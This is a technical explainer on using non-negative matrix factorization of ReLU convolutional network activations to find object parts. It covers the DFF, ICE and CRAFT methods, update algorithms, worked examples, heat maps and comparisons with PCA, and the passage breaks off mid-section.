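# Non-negative matrix factorization of convolutional network activations for finding parts and objects

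## What does it mean to factorize a network's activations?

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two much smaller non-negative tables. Engineers and statisticians have used it to separate the sources in a sound recording, sort documents by topic and recognize faces. Since 2018 researchers have also applied it to activations, the numbers that a convolutional neural network computes on the way from an image to its output, to produce a handful of heat maps for each image. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) factorized the activations for a set of photographs of the pyramids, using a network whose training labels did not include pyramids. One heat map picked out the pyramids, another the animals and another the people, consistently across the photographs.

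### From images to a matrix

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer applies a fixed set of learned detectors, called channels, at every position on a regular grid over the image. The output is a block of numbers, called the layer's feature map for the image, with two spatial dimensions and a third that indexes the channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes this block as a cube and reports that early layers detect edges, while later ones detect more elaborate shapes and parts of objects.

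The grid usually becomes coarser from layer to layer. A 224 × 224 pixel image may end up as a grid of 14 × 14 positions. Each position then corresponds to a patch 16 pixels wide, though its values also depend on a wider area around the patch. The network's designer chooses the number of channels, which is often 256 or 512 in deep layers.

Many convolutional networks then apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x, 0), which turns −1.3 into 0 and leaves 2.1 unchanged. Every entry of the resulting feature map is zero or positive, as NMF requires of its input.

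Factorization requires a matrix, but a layer's activations for an image form a three-dimensional block. Collins and colleagues therefore turn each position into a row with one column per channel, and stack the rows from all the images. For example, 100 images with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels give an activation matrix A with 19,600 rows (196 per image) and 512 columns, or about 10 million numbers. The images can differ in size, since a larger one adds more rows.

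Flattening discards the layout, so the algorithm has no information about which rows were neighbours or which image a row came from. Shuffling the rows leaves the factors unchanged. If a heat map later shows one compact region, the compactness comes from the activations, because NMF does not favour compact regions.

### Why single channels are an awkward unit

Each column of A holds one channel's activations, and placing its 196 numbers for an image back on the grid gives a map of where that detector responded. Olah and colleagues built visual interfaces from such maps, but judged that even hundreds of channels can overwhelm a user. In the example above, one image produces 100,352 activations, which form 512 maps when grouped by channel.

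Much of this material is redundant. The activations of many channels rise and fall together, and other channels hardly respond to a given picture. GoogLeNet, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues examined, has several channels for floppy ears that differ slightly in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they detect. Finding where the network detected floppy ears means checking all of these channels.

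In the opposite mismatch, one channel responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a channel polysemantic. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, document a case in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Channel 1660 of its penultimate layer responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To test whether a shared visual property might explain this, they computed which channels of the preceding layer drove the response to each class. The two profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same profile. This was below their threshold of 0.5 for calling a channel polysemantic. However, Olah and colleagues found that many of GoogLeNet's neurons seem to correspond to recognizable ideas.

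Weighted combinations of channels can in principle deal with both problems. One combination can group the ear detectors, and channel 1660 can belong to two others, one with channels that respond to clocks and one with channels that respond to cauliflowers.

### The approximation A ≈ HW

Matrix factorization is a search for such combinations. The user chooses their number k, the rank, and the algorithm approximates A by a product:

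A ≈ HW

With k = 5, H has 19,600 rows and 5 columns, and W has 5 rows and 512 columns. A row of W is a direction in channel space, a list of 512 weights, one for each channel. The matching column of H holds one coefficient for every position in every image, a measure of how strongly that direction is present there. A row of W and its column of H together make up a factor. For a single position i the approximation reads

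Aᵢ ≈ Hᵢ₁W₁ + Hᵢ₂W₂ + … + HᵢₖWₖ

where Aᵢ is the row of activations at that position and W₁ to Wₖ are the rows of W.

Suppose there were only three channels and two factors, W₁ = (4, 2, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 3). If the activations at a position are (8, 5, 3), they equal 2W₁ + 1W₂ exactly, so the position's coefficients are 2 and 1. Both factors include the middle channel, and the first contributes 4 of its activation of 5 and the second contributes 1.

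Real activations seldom factorize this neatly. H contains 98,000 numbers and W 2,560, together about a hundredth of what A contains, so they have to leave something out. The difference, A − HW, is called the residual. Standard NMF starts with a guess for H and W and improves it step by step, keeping both non-negative, to try to minimize the sum of the squared entries of the residual, written ‖A − HW‖².

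To turn a factor into a heat map, we put its 196 coefficients for one image back on the 14 × 14 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. A person, not the algorithm, then looks at the maps and decides that the factor stands for "head" or "wheel". This interpretation is a concept. Many papers use "concept" for the row of W itself, which blurs the difference between the direction the algorithm computed and what someone takes it to mean.

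### PCA, k-means and NMF as one family

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe several methods, including NMF, as minimizing ‖A − HW‖² under different constraints. K-means clustering requires each row of H to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it assigns every position to exactly one of k centres, which are the rows of W. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally starts by subtracting the mean from the data. It requires the rows of W to be perpendicular and of length one, and allows negative entries in both matrices. NMF requires only that H and W have no negative entries.

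K-means has to assign the position (8, 5, 3) to one centre or the other, while NMF can describe it as a mixture. PCA can also describe it as a mixture, but one component may add too much in some channel and another may then subtract the excess. Collins and colleagues regard this cancelling as the reason individual PCA components are hard to interpret.

The constraints also limit how closely each method can reproduce A. PCA has the least squared error of any factorization at a given rank. The centres of k-means are averages of rows of A, so they are non-negative when A is. Every k-means solution is then also a permissible NMF solution, so the best NMF has an error at least as large as that of PCA and at most as large as that of k-means. Fel and colleagues measured relative errors of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means at the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, averaged over ten classes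 of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two other networks gave the same order. NMF was thus only slightly less accurate than PCA, though none of the three methods came close to reproducing A fully.

Their scheme includes a fourth method, the sparse autoencoder, which computes H from A with a small neural network and limits the number of non-zero coefficients. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) extend the list and repeat that the methods "only differ in their constraints".

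### How the method reached neural networks

Paatero and Tapper published a form of non-negative matrix factorization in 1994. Its association with parts of objects dates from *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999), which applied it to 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels, using 49 factors. The factors looked like mouths, noses and other parts of a face, with several versions of each. PCA and vector quantization, a relative of k-means, produced whole faces instead.

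In that experiment, each row of the matrix A in A ≈ HW is a face and each column is a pixel. Each factor is therefore tied to particular pixels, so a factor for a nose in the middle of the frame can't also represent a nose in the corner. Lee and Seung cautioned that their success with faces did not imply success with objects that are highly articulated or seen from extremely different viewpoints. With feature maps, the columns are channels instead of pixels, so a factor has no location of its own and the same factor can appear wherever there is a head in the picture. How well this works for a head in an unusual pose depends on whether the network's channels respond to it much as they do to other heads.

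In an article in the online journal Distill, dated 6 March 2018, Olah and colleagues flattened the activations of a GoogLeNet layer into a matrix of positions and channels. They applied NMF to this matrix, one image at a time, to obtain a small number of neuron groups for their interface. Collins and colleagues published their method, Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), in June 2018. They stacked the activations of several images, so that one can follow a factor across images, and scored the heat maps against hand-labelled objects and parts. The Distill article had appeared three months earlier, although Collins and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had proposed applying NMF to a trained network's activations before. Schwalbe (2022) also gets the order wrong in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, by crediting the first unsupervised search for concepts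 spread over many channels to Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), a clustering method that Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, credit the Distill article. Their method, ICE, which appeared at a conference in 2021, added a way to feed the factorization back into the network. They replaced A with HW, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the prediction changed. They also tested with human participants whether the factors made sense. They compared k-means, PCA and NMF and favoured NMF, so Rocchi and colleagues mistakenly classify ICE under the constraint that defines PCA.

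*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022; published at a conference in 2023) added a second factorization at an earlier layer that splits a factor into finer ones, a score, based on Sobol indices (a tool from sensitivity analysis), for each factor's influence on the prediction, and maps that trace a factor back to individual pixels. It also cuts crops out of the images, runs each crop through the network and averages every channel over the grid, so a row of A now describes a whole crop. Fel and colleagues justify this by saying that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts. The construction of ICE gives little support for this claim, since the rows of its matrix carry no coordinates. The two patches of grass could end up in different factors only if the channels responded differently to them.

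These papers use conflicting letters, and W in particular changes its shape from one to the next.

| Work | One row of A | Notation in the paper | Its symbols for H and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Seung | one face | V ≈ WH, with faces as columns | H and W, both transposed |
| Collins and colleagues (DFF) | one position in one image | A ≈ HW | H and W |
| Zhang and colleagues (ICE) | one position in one image | V = SP + U, where U is the residual | S and P |
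| Fel and colleagues (CRAFT) | one image crop | A ≈ UWᵀ | U and Wᵀ |

*FACE* (2025) adds to the NMF objective a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions from A and from HW. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) uses NMF to find concepts, as CRAFT does, and then trains a separate classifier on a graph of those concepts. NMF is now one of several methods for studying neural networks' internals, alongside sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, calls classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations because they can be negative, and reports that most later work has used Semi-NMF, a variant that allows negative entries in W. This objection does not apply to a convolutional layer followed by ReLU, because ReLU's output is never negative.

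## How are the factors computed and turned into maps and pictures?

No known formula gives the non-negative H and W with the smallest squared error. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, points out that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody has found a fast method that always solves it. Programs therefore start with a guess and improve it.

Finding H and W is much easier when one of them stays fixed. For a fixed W, the squared error ‖A − HW‖² is a convex, bowl-shaped function of H, so a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in a hollow above the lowest point. The same holds for W when H is fixed, but not for both together. Almost all NMF programs therefore alternate between improving H and improving W.

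### Multiplicative updates

The best-known rule for these steps comes from Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. For A ≈ HW it reads

H ← H × (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ)

W ← W × (HᵀA) / (HᵀHW)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The signs × and / outside the brackets work entry by entry, so each entry of H has its own multiplier.

For a given position and factor, the entry of AWᵀ is the sum of the position's activations, each weighted by the factor's weight for that channel. The entry of HWWᵀ is the same sum computed from the approximation HW instead of A. The coefficient grows when the first sum is larger than the second, because their ratio is then above 1, and shrinks when it is smaller. When HW equals A, every ratio is 1 and no coefficient changes.

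The updates never subtract. They multiply, add and divide numbers that are already non-negative, so no entry can become negative.

It is less obvious that the error can't rise, because each update changes many entries at once. Lee and Seung prove this for one row of A at a time. Call the row a, its current coefficients h′ and half its squared error F(h) = ½‖a − hW‖². They construct a second function,

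G(h) = F(h′) + Σⱼ gⱼ(hⱼ − h′ⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Kⱼ(hⱼ − h′ⱼ)²

where gⱼ = (h′WWᵀ)ⱼ − (aWᵀ)ⱼ is the slope of F at the current coefficients and Kⱼ = (h′WWᵀ)ⱼ / h′ⱼ. G equals F at h′ and is nowhere below it. G also contains no products of two different coefficients, so one can minimize it for each coefficient separately. The minimum lies at hⱼ = h′ⱼ − gⱼ/Kⱼ, which simplifies to the multiplicative update. At the new coefficients, F is at most G, and G is at most its value at the old ones, which was the old error.

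The proof that G never drops below F relies on non-negativity. The gap between them is a sum of squares, each multiplied by an entry of WWᵀ and by current coefficients. If some of these entries or coefficients were negative, the gap could be negative too. The formula for the minimum also shows that the update is a form of gradient descent, which moves each coefficient against its slope. Ordinary gradient descent requires the user to choose a step size, and Lee and Seung describe it as very sensitive to that choice. This update sets a separate step size, 1/Kⱼ, for each coefficient.

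### A worked example

Suppose A has four positions and three channels, with rows (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3). Let the initial W have two rows, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and let every entry of the initial H be 1. Every row of HW is then (1, 2, 1), and the squared error is 24.

For the first position, AWᵀ has the entries 3 and 1, and HWWᵀ has 3 and 3. The first coefficient therefore stays at 1 and the second falls to 1/3. The table gives the result for all four positions. Its fourth column is for coordinate descent, a faster method explained below.

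| Row of A | Coefficients at the start | After one multiplicative update of H | After one coordinate-descent pass over H | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1, 1 | 1, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 1, 1 | 2, 2/3 | 2.5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| (0, 1, 3) | 1, 1 | 1/3, 4/3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| (2, 2, 3) | 1, 1 | 4/3, 5/3 | 1.5, 1.75 | 1, 1 |
| Squared error | 24 | 12.67 | 8.88 | 0 |

The exact factorization uses a different W, with rows (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). The updates approach it quickly at first. Updating W after H gives the rows (1.84, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.67, 1.76) and lowers the error to 2.90, and a second update of H lowers it to 0.49. By then, the second coefficient of the first position, which should be zero, has fallen from 1 to 0.33 to 0.13. Each update multiplies it by a positive number, so it keeps getting closer to zero but never reaches it.

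The two zeros in W are still zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. In this example they happen to be in the right places. If the first row of W had started as (1, 0, 0), the first factor could never have gained any weight on the middle channel, and the error could never have fallen below about 4.15, although an exact factorization exists.

Repeated updates are not guaranteed to converge to a locally optimal factorization, although Lee and Seung concluded that they were. Gillis points out that an entry can be stuck at zero even when raising it would reduce the error. Starting with positive numbers does not fully prevent this, because a computer may round a tiny entry down to zero. *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) avoids the problem by keeping every entry at or above 10⁻¹⁶.

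### Faster methods and better starts

Coordinate descent works on one factor at a time. To update column j of H, it subtracts the contributions of all the other factors from A, finds the best coefficients for factor j by ordinary least squares and replaces negative results with zero:

Hⱼ ← max(0, (AWⱼᵀ − Σₗ≠ⱼ Hₗ(WₗWⱼᵀ)) / ‖Wⱼ‖²)

Here Hⱼ is a column of H and Wⱼ is a row of W. The rule for W has the same form. In the worked example, one pass over the two columns of H sets every entry that should be zero to exactly zero and lowers the error to 8.88, compared with 12.67 for the multiplicative update. An entry that reaches zero can become positive again, because the formula recomputes it instead of multiplying its old value.

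Gillis compared the methods on Lee and Seung's face photographs and on a collection of text documents, running each method from the same ten random starts. Coordinate descent reached the lowest error in the time allowed on both, while multiplicative updates converged slowly. Coordinate descent is also the default in *NMF* from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, which runs for at most 200 iterations unless the user changes the limit. A run that stops at this limit may still be some way from the minimum it was approaching.

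Collins and colleagues nevertheless chose multiplicative updates for DFF because these updates consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform quickly. In 2018 they reported that their program could factorize the activations of more than 6,000 images at once, with five factors, in less than a millisecond per image on an NVIDIA Titan X. With 14 × 14 positions per image, the matrix has about 1.2 million rows.

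The order of multiplication in HWWᵀ greatly affects the amount of computation. For 100 such images, 512 channels and five factors, computing HW first and then multiplying by Wᵀ takes about 100 million multiplications. Computing the 5 × 5 matrix WWᵀ first and then multiplying H by it gives the same result with about half a million.

Whichever method a program uses, different starting points can lead to different factors. Collins and colleagues repeated their factorizations from different starting points and found some spread in how well the factors matched labelled parts. A common precaution, which Gillis mentions, is to run the program several times and keep the result with the lowest error. This doesn't always settle which factors to report, because different factors can sometimes fit equally well, as Fu, Huang and colleagues explain in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data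 Analytics* (2018).

Many programs start from a singular value decomposition (SVD) instead of random numbers. The SVD writes A as a sum of components, like PCA but without first subtracting the mean. Each component is a column of coefficients multiplied by a row of weights, and both usually contain positive and negative numbers. Since two negatives multiply to a positive, the program keeps either the positive parts of both or the negative parts of both with their signs reversed, whichever pair is larger.

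Such a start contains many zeros, which multiplicative updates can never change. The scikit-learn source code, in a copy hosted by ibex, includes a warning against this combination. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.NMF*, the library's default start replaces the zeros with the average of A if the number of factors is no larger than either dimension of the matrix. An SVD-based start also gives the same factors on every run, which can hide how much they depend on the start.

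### Scoring a new image

Suppose someone has computed factors from 100 photographs of dogs and wants to look for them in another photograph. In ICE, Zhang and colleagues keep W fixed, pass the new image through the network up to the same layer, flatten its feature map and compute only H. Running NMF again would produce new factors, and the new third factor might be unrelated to the old one.

With the factors W fixed, finding the coefficients is a non-negative least squares problem, which is easier than full NMF. Each position has its own small problem with k unknowns, which can be solved independently of every other position and image. If no row of W is a linear combination of the others, there is exactly one best solution, and the starting values affect only how long the search takes. scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.non_negative_factorization* can hold the factors fixed, though it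 calls the factors H and the coefficients W. It starts the coefficients at zero for coordinate descent and at a positive constant for multiplicative updates, because multiplicative updates cannot change a coefficient that is zero.

A quicker approximation computes the coefficients by ordinary least squares, as AWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹, without requiring them to be non-negative, and then sets the negative ones to zero. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, start from this solution and can then refine it with gradient steps, setting negative values to zero after each step.

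Clipping negative least-squares coefficients to zero does not quite give the correct non-negative solution. For the exact W from the worked example and a new position with activations (10, 0, 0), ordinary least squares gives coefficients of 4.08 and −0.41, which clip to 4.08 and 0. The correct non-negative solution is 4 and 0. The first coefficient was slightly larger to offset what the second subtracted, and clipping removes the subtraction without adjusting the first. This error can be larger when the factors overlap more.

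This position also shows a risk in reusing factors. Its coefficient of 4 is twice the largest in the original four positions, so a heat map would show a very strong match. But the approximation is (8, 4, 0), with a 4 in the middle channel where the position has 0. The squared residual is 20, a fifth of the squared length of the activations. A fixed W can describe new activations only in terms of the old factors, so large residuals are a reason to distrust the coefficients.

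Zhang and colleagues describe the coefficients as the lengths of projections onto the factors. This would be correct if the factors were perpendicular and had length one, but NMF requires neither. Projecting (2, 2, 3) onto each row of the exact W separately gives 1.2 times the first row and 1.1 times the second, while the correct coefficients are both 1. The projections are too large because the two factors share the middle channel, which is therefore counted twice.

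### From coefficients to heat maps

If the four positions in the worked example form a 2 × 2 grid, read left to right and top to bottom, the first column of the exact H, (1, 2, 0, 1), becomes a map with 1 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The second factor's map has zeros in the top row and ones in the bottom row. With several images, the program first splits each column of H into one piece per image.

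Different factors' maps are not on a common scale. Doubling a row of W and halving the corresponding column of H leaves HW unchanged but makes the map half as strong, so a brighter map does not necessarily mean that its factor matters more. Akash and colleagues compare factors by multiplying the length of the column of H by the length of the row of W, because this product is unaffected by such rescaling.

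Collins and colleagues enlarge the maps by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. For example, between neighbouring grid positions with coefficients 0 and 2, the map rises through 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The enlarged map looks more detailed than the original grid but contains no new information. Collins and colleagues describe their maps as coarse, with blobs that do not line up perfectly with the objects. The edge of a blob is therefore poor evidence of which pixels the network responded to.

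A threshold turns a heat map into a definite region. Zhang and colleagues rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and then highlight everything above 0.5. On the first map of the example, this selects only the top-right position, because the coefficients of 1 become exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold. The top-left position, (2, 1, 0), consists entirely of the first factor, but it is excluded because its activations are weak and its coefficient is therefore low.

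Rescaling each image separately also highlights something even in an image where the factor is almost absent, because the highest value becomes 1 however small it was. Collins and colleagues instead use one threshold for all the images in a set, the 75th percentile of the factor's values, so an image without the object can remain blank. However, this threshold usually marks about a quarter of the total area, whether the object takes up a tenth of that area or half of it.

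Collins and colleagues also tested refining the heat maps with a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each pixel by balancing the enlarged heat maps against a penalty for labelling similar, nearby pixels differently. The refined outlines are sharper and tend to follow edges in the photograph, which is useful for cutting out objects. In their tests, the refinement improved the match with the heads of cows but slightly worsened it for the necks and torsos of horses. The extra precision comes from the photograph's pixels and not from the factorized activations, so judging what a layer represents requires looking at the unrefined maps as well.

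### Example images and synthesized images

A heat map shows where a factor is active in one image, but naming the factor usually requires looking at several images. Zhang and colleagues average each factor's coefficients over the grid, pick the images with the highest averages, and highlight the relevant region in each. A person then looks for what the regions have in common.

Ranking images by a factor's average coefficient favours things that cover a large area. A dog's head that occupies 4 of 196 positions with a coefficient of 10 has an average of 0.20, while grass that covers 100 positions with a coefficient of 1 has an average of 0.51. If a factor is active on both, its top examples could all be lawns. Ranking by the highest coefficient would favour the head, but could select images because of a single unusual position.

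The top examples are also the ones most likely to look alike. Akash and colleagues object that a factor from ICE, CRAFT or FACE may highlight the body of an electric guitar in one image and the fretboard in another. They illustrate this with selected images, which show that the problem can occur but don't show how common it is. Their own rival method ties each factor to a phrase such as "maple neck" before computing W. A simple way to check whether a name suggested by the top examples still fits is to look at randomly chosen images with middling coefficients.

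Another approach is to create an image that excites the factor. A notebook for Lucid, the visualization library that accompanied Olah and colleagues' article, does this for a photograph of a dog and a cat. It factorizes the activations of one GoogLeNet layer into six factors. For each row of W, it synthesizes a picture 80 pixels wide by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to strengthen the layer's response in that row's direction. The six pictures appear as icons beside the heat maps.

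Such an icon has no background or neighbouring objects, so it can reveal a texture or shape that is hard to notice in photographs. But it shows what could excite the factor, which may differ from what did so in the photograph. If the search measures the response by multiplying the activations by the factor's weights and adding up the results, it may also favour a large activation in one channel over the right proportions across channels. For the factor (2, 1, 0), the activations (4, 2, 0) have exactly the right proportions and score 10, but (10, 0, 0) scores 20 without using the middle channel. The resulting icon might depict mainly what the most heavily weighted channel detects. Comparing it with photographs in which the factor has high coefficients helps to reveal such a mismatch.

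## Why does non-negativity suit rectified activations, and what is done when activations can be negative?

NMF requires non-negative input, and ReLU produces non-negative output. Early papers rely on this match. Collins and colleagues call NMF "naturally applicable" to such layers, and Zhang and colleagues assume non-negative activations because most convolutional networks at the time used ReLU.

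NMF can be applied to ReLU activations because they are non-negative, but this does not show that it finds anything the network uses. Word counts and the ReLU activations of an untrained network with random weights are also non-negative, and NMF would return k factors for both.

Non-negativity makes the factors easier to relate to the network. ReLU acts on each channel separately, so a zero always means that the channel's detector did not respond. A row of W without negative entries has the same form as a real row of activations, so one can compare it with the activations at actual positions or pass it to later layers. This holds only for activations read after the ReLU, since the convolution before it produces values of either sign.

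There are two better reasons to expect meaningful factors. Non-negative factors can only add, so they cannot cancel each other, and the exact zeros in rectified activations rule out many factorizations.

### Sums without cancellation

The worked example had four positions with activations (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3), which are exact sums of the patterns W₁ = (2, 1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 3). PCA first subtracts the mean, (2, 1.5, 1.5), and then finds two components, about (0.68, 0.10, −0.72) and (0.59, 0.51, 0.63). The first accounts for 81% of the variance.

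Each component mixes the two patterns. The first is 0.34W₁ − 0.24W₂, a difference between them, and the second is 0.30W₁ + 0.21W₂, a rough measure of total activation. The table compares the coefficients that the two methods give to each position.

| Row of A | NMF coefficients | PCA coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1.04, −1.19 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2, 0 | 2.50, 0.49 |
| (0, 1, 3) | 0, 1 | −2.50, −0.49 |
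| (2, 2, 3) | 1, 1 | −1.04, 1.19 |

PCA loses no information here, because the mean and both components reproduce A exactly. But its coefficients don't directly measure how much of a pattern is at a position. The first and last positions contain the same amount of W₁, and NMF gives both a coefficient of 1. PCA gives them opposite coefficients, because the last position also contains W₂, which offsets W₁ in the first component.

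The third channel at the first position shows the cancellation. Its activation is zero, which PCA reconstructs as 1.50 − 0.75 − 0.75, the mean minus a contribution from each of the two components. In NMF, the first factor has no weight on that channel and the second factor is absent from that position, so both contributions are zero and no subtraction is needed.

PCA could not have returned the patterns W₁ and W₂, even if they were the only structure in the data, because its components must be perpendicular. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no channel is active in both, and W₁ and W₂ share the middle channel. In a real layer with hundreds of channels, patterns will usually overlap somewhere, so PCA has to mix them and use negative weights to make its components perpendicular.

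This is a good argument that NMF coefficients are easier to read than PCA coefficients, but a weaker one that the factors correspond to parts of objects. With as many factors as channels, one exact NMF solution sets H to A and makes each factor a single channel. With fewer factors, NMF separates two patterns only if they vary somewhat independently. If the fur and grass channels always rose and fell together in the chosen images, one factor could describe both without error.

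*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is often the starting point for the claim that NMF's groups of channels make more sense than those of other factorizations. In it, Olah and colleagues wrote that the groups "seem more independent and semantically meaningful" than groups found without the non-negativity constraint. They said this was their experience and gave no measurement. Zhang and colleagues later tested a similar hypothesis with human participants.

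### What the zeros imply

ReLU outputs exact zeros, and these restrict the possible factorizations. If an entry of A is zero and HW equals A, then the corresponding sum

Hᵢ₁W₁ⱼ + Hᵢ₂W₂ⱼ + … + HᵢₖWₖⱼ

must be zero as well. Its terms cannot be negative, so none can offset another and each has to be zero. For every factor, either the factor is absent from position i or it has no weight on channel j. In PCA, a zero activation implies nothing of the kind, as the sum 1.50 − 0.75 − 0.75 showed.

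In a poster accompanying their paper, Collins and colleagues argue that these "true zeros" make the factorization less ill-posed, meaning that fewer answers fit the data. The worked example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose we know only A and want two non-negative factors that reproduce it exactly.

- The third channel is active at some positions, so at least one factor has weight on it. Call this factor 2.
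- The third channel is zero at the first two positions, so factor 2 must be absent from both.
- These positions therefore consist entirely of factor 1, which must be a multiple of (2, 1, 0).
- The first channel is zero at the third position. Factor 1 has weight on this channel, so it must be absent there.
- The third position therefore consists entirely of factor 2, which must be a multiple of (0, 1, 3).

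Three zeros were enough to determine both factors, apart from their scale and order. If the network had produced only the rows (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3), there would have been no zeros to narrow the choice. The same two patterns reproduce these rows exactly, with coefficients 1, 1 and 2, 1, but the rows themselves would also work as factors, as would infinitely many pairs in between. Mathematicians have worked out which arrangements of zeros guarantee a single answer, and having many zeros is not enough.

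The argument is weaker in practice because real factorizations are approximate. A value of 0.1 in HW where A has a zero adds only 0.01 to the squared error, so minimizing the total error can produce such a value if it reduces the error elsewhere by more. The zeros in A therefore push coefficients and weights towards zero without forcing them to be exactly zero.

The number of zeros in A also depends on what each row describes. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues average each channel over a crop, and this average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position in the crop. Their matrix therefore tends to contain fewer zeros than a matrix of single positions from the same layer. For example, if a channel has an activation of 0.5 at one position of a 14 × 14 grid and zero at the rest, its average is about 0.003.

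Fel and colleagues give a slightly different account. They write that the constraints encourage sparse factors and coefficients, and that NMF can also fill in missing data, which they connect with the zeros left by ReLU. The sparsity claim fits the argument above, although nothing in the NMF objective rewards sparsity directly, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists limited sparsity among the method's weaknesses. The missing-data claim fits standard NMF poorly, because the squared error treats a zero as a measured value. If an entry of A is 0 and the matching entry of HW is 2, the error increases by 4. Filling in missing values would require leaving the zeros out of the error.

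### Factors as the edges of a cone

Geometry connects the arguments about cancellation and zeros. Each row of A can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per channel. In the worked example, this space has three dimensions, and rectified activations lie in the region where no coordinate is negative.

A factor is a ray that starts at the origin. Points on the same ray have the same proportions across channels and differ only in strength, as (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) do. All the points that one can reach by adding non-negative amounts of the factors form a cone:

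C = {h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + … + hₖWₖ, with every hⱼ ≥ 0}

With two factors, the cone is a flat wedge between two rays. In the example, the first two positions lie on one edge of the wedge, the third lies on the other edge, and (2, 2, 3) lies inside. The position (10, 0, 0) from the discussion of new images lies outside, and its best approximation, (8, 4, 0), is the closest point in the wedge.

NMF is thus a search for k rays whose cone passes as close as possible to the data. The rays must stay in the non-negative corner. A position where the third channel is zero lies on that channel's wall of the corner. In the example, both edges of the wedge lie against a wall. Moving either edge outwards would give a factor a negative weight, and moving it inwards would leave some positions outside the wedge. If all the data lay well away from the walls, the edges could move outwards without any loss of accuracy.

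Rocchi and colleagues use the same construction, which they call a "concept cone", to describe many methods at once. Their definition requires the coefficients to be non-negative but allows the directions to have negative entries, so a concept cone can extend beyond the non-negative region that contains rectified activations. NMF is the special case in which the cone stays inside that region. They argue that sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models also produce such cones. Concept bottleneck models predict labelled concepts and then classify an image from those predictions.

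One method's factors can express a direction that another method found if the direction lies in their cone. In the example, the two factors can express the pattern (2, 2, 3) but not the first principal component, which would require subtracting W₂. Rocchi and colleagues use measures based on this idea to check whether directions learned by a sparse autoencoder can reproduce directions learned from human labels.

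Their unification goes a little too far in stating that the coefficients are non-negative in all the unsupervised methods they list, because the list includes the constraint that defines PCA, which permits negative coefficients. PCA with k components can represent any point in a flat k-dimensional space through the mean, and this space has no edges that could single out particular patterns.

### What the constraint costs

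NMF's most direct drawback is lower accuracy. PCA has lower error at a given rank, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also better preserves the network's output. They say NMF is handicapped because it has to avoid negative numbers and has no separate term for the mean.

In the worked example, the second handicap, not subtracting the mean, explains the whole difference at rank 1. The best single NMF factor leaves a squared error of 14.30, while PCA with one component leaves 3.34. Removing the non-negativity constraint without subtracting the mean would leave the error at 14.30, because the best single-factor approximation of a non-negative matrix can always be chosen to be non-negative. PCA has the lower error, but it reconstructs the position (4, 2, 0) as (3.71, 1.75, −0.31), which the layer could not have produced because its activations are never negative. Users also have to read every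 PCA coefficient as a deviation from the average of the chosen images, and a different set of images would change that average.

Another drawback is that concepts may be missed when a network signals them by inhibiting neurons. *What is Missing?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to the absence of a concept because the concept actively inhibits them, and notes that most concept discovery methods are not designed to find such cases because they look for high activations or positive relevance.

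Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 all over a road and drops to 0 at the wheels of a car, because wheels inhibit it. A factor for "wheel" would need a weight of −3 on this channel, which NMF does not allow. NMF instead produces a factor with a high coefficient on the road and zero at the wheels. The wheels still appear in the heat map as a hole, but someone who names factors by their brightest regions would call this one "road". A synthesized image would not help either, since maximizing the response of such a neuron yields a picture that leaves out the inhibiting concept (*What is Missing?*).

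A related objection is that a strong non-negative factor can lower a class's score, because later layers multiply the activations by weights of either sign. Zhang and colleagues show this most clearly for a final convolutional layer followed by averaging over the grid and one linear classifier. If v is the list of a class's weights for the channels, each row Wⱼ contributes its average coefficient times Wⱼv to the class's score, where Wⱼv is the sum over channels of the factor's weight times the class's weight. The residual and a constant supply the rest of the score.

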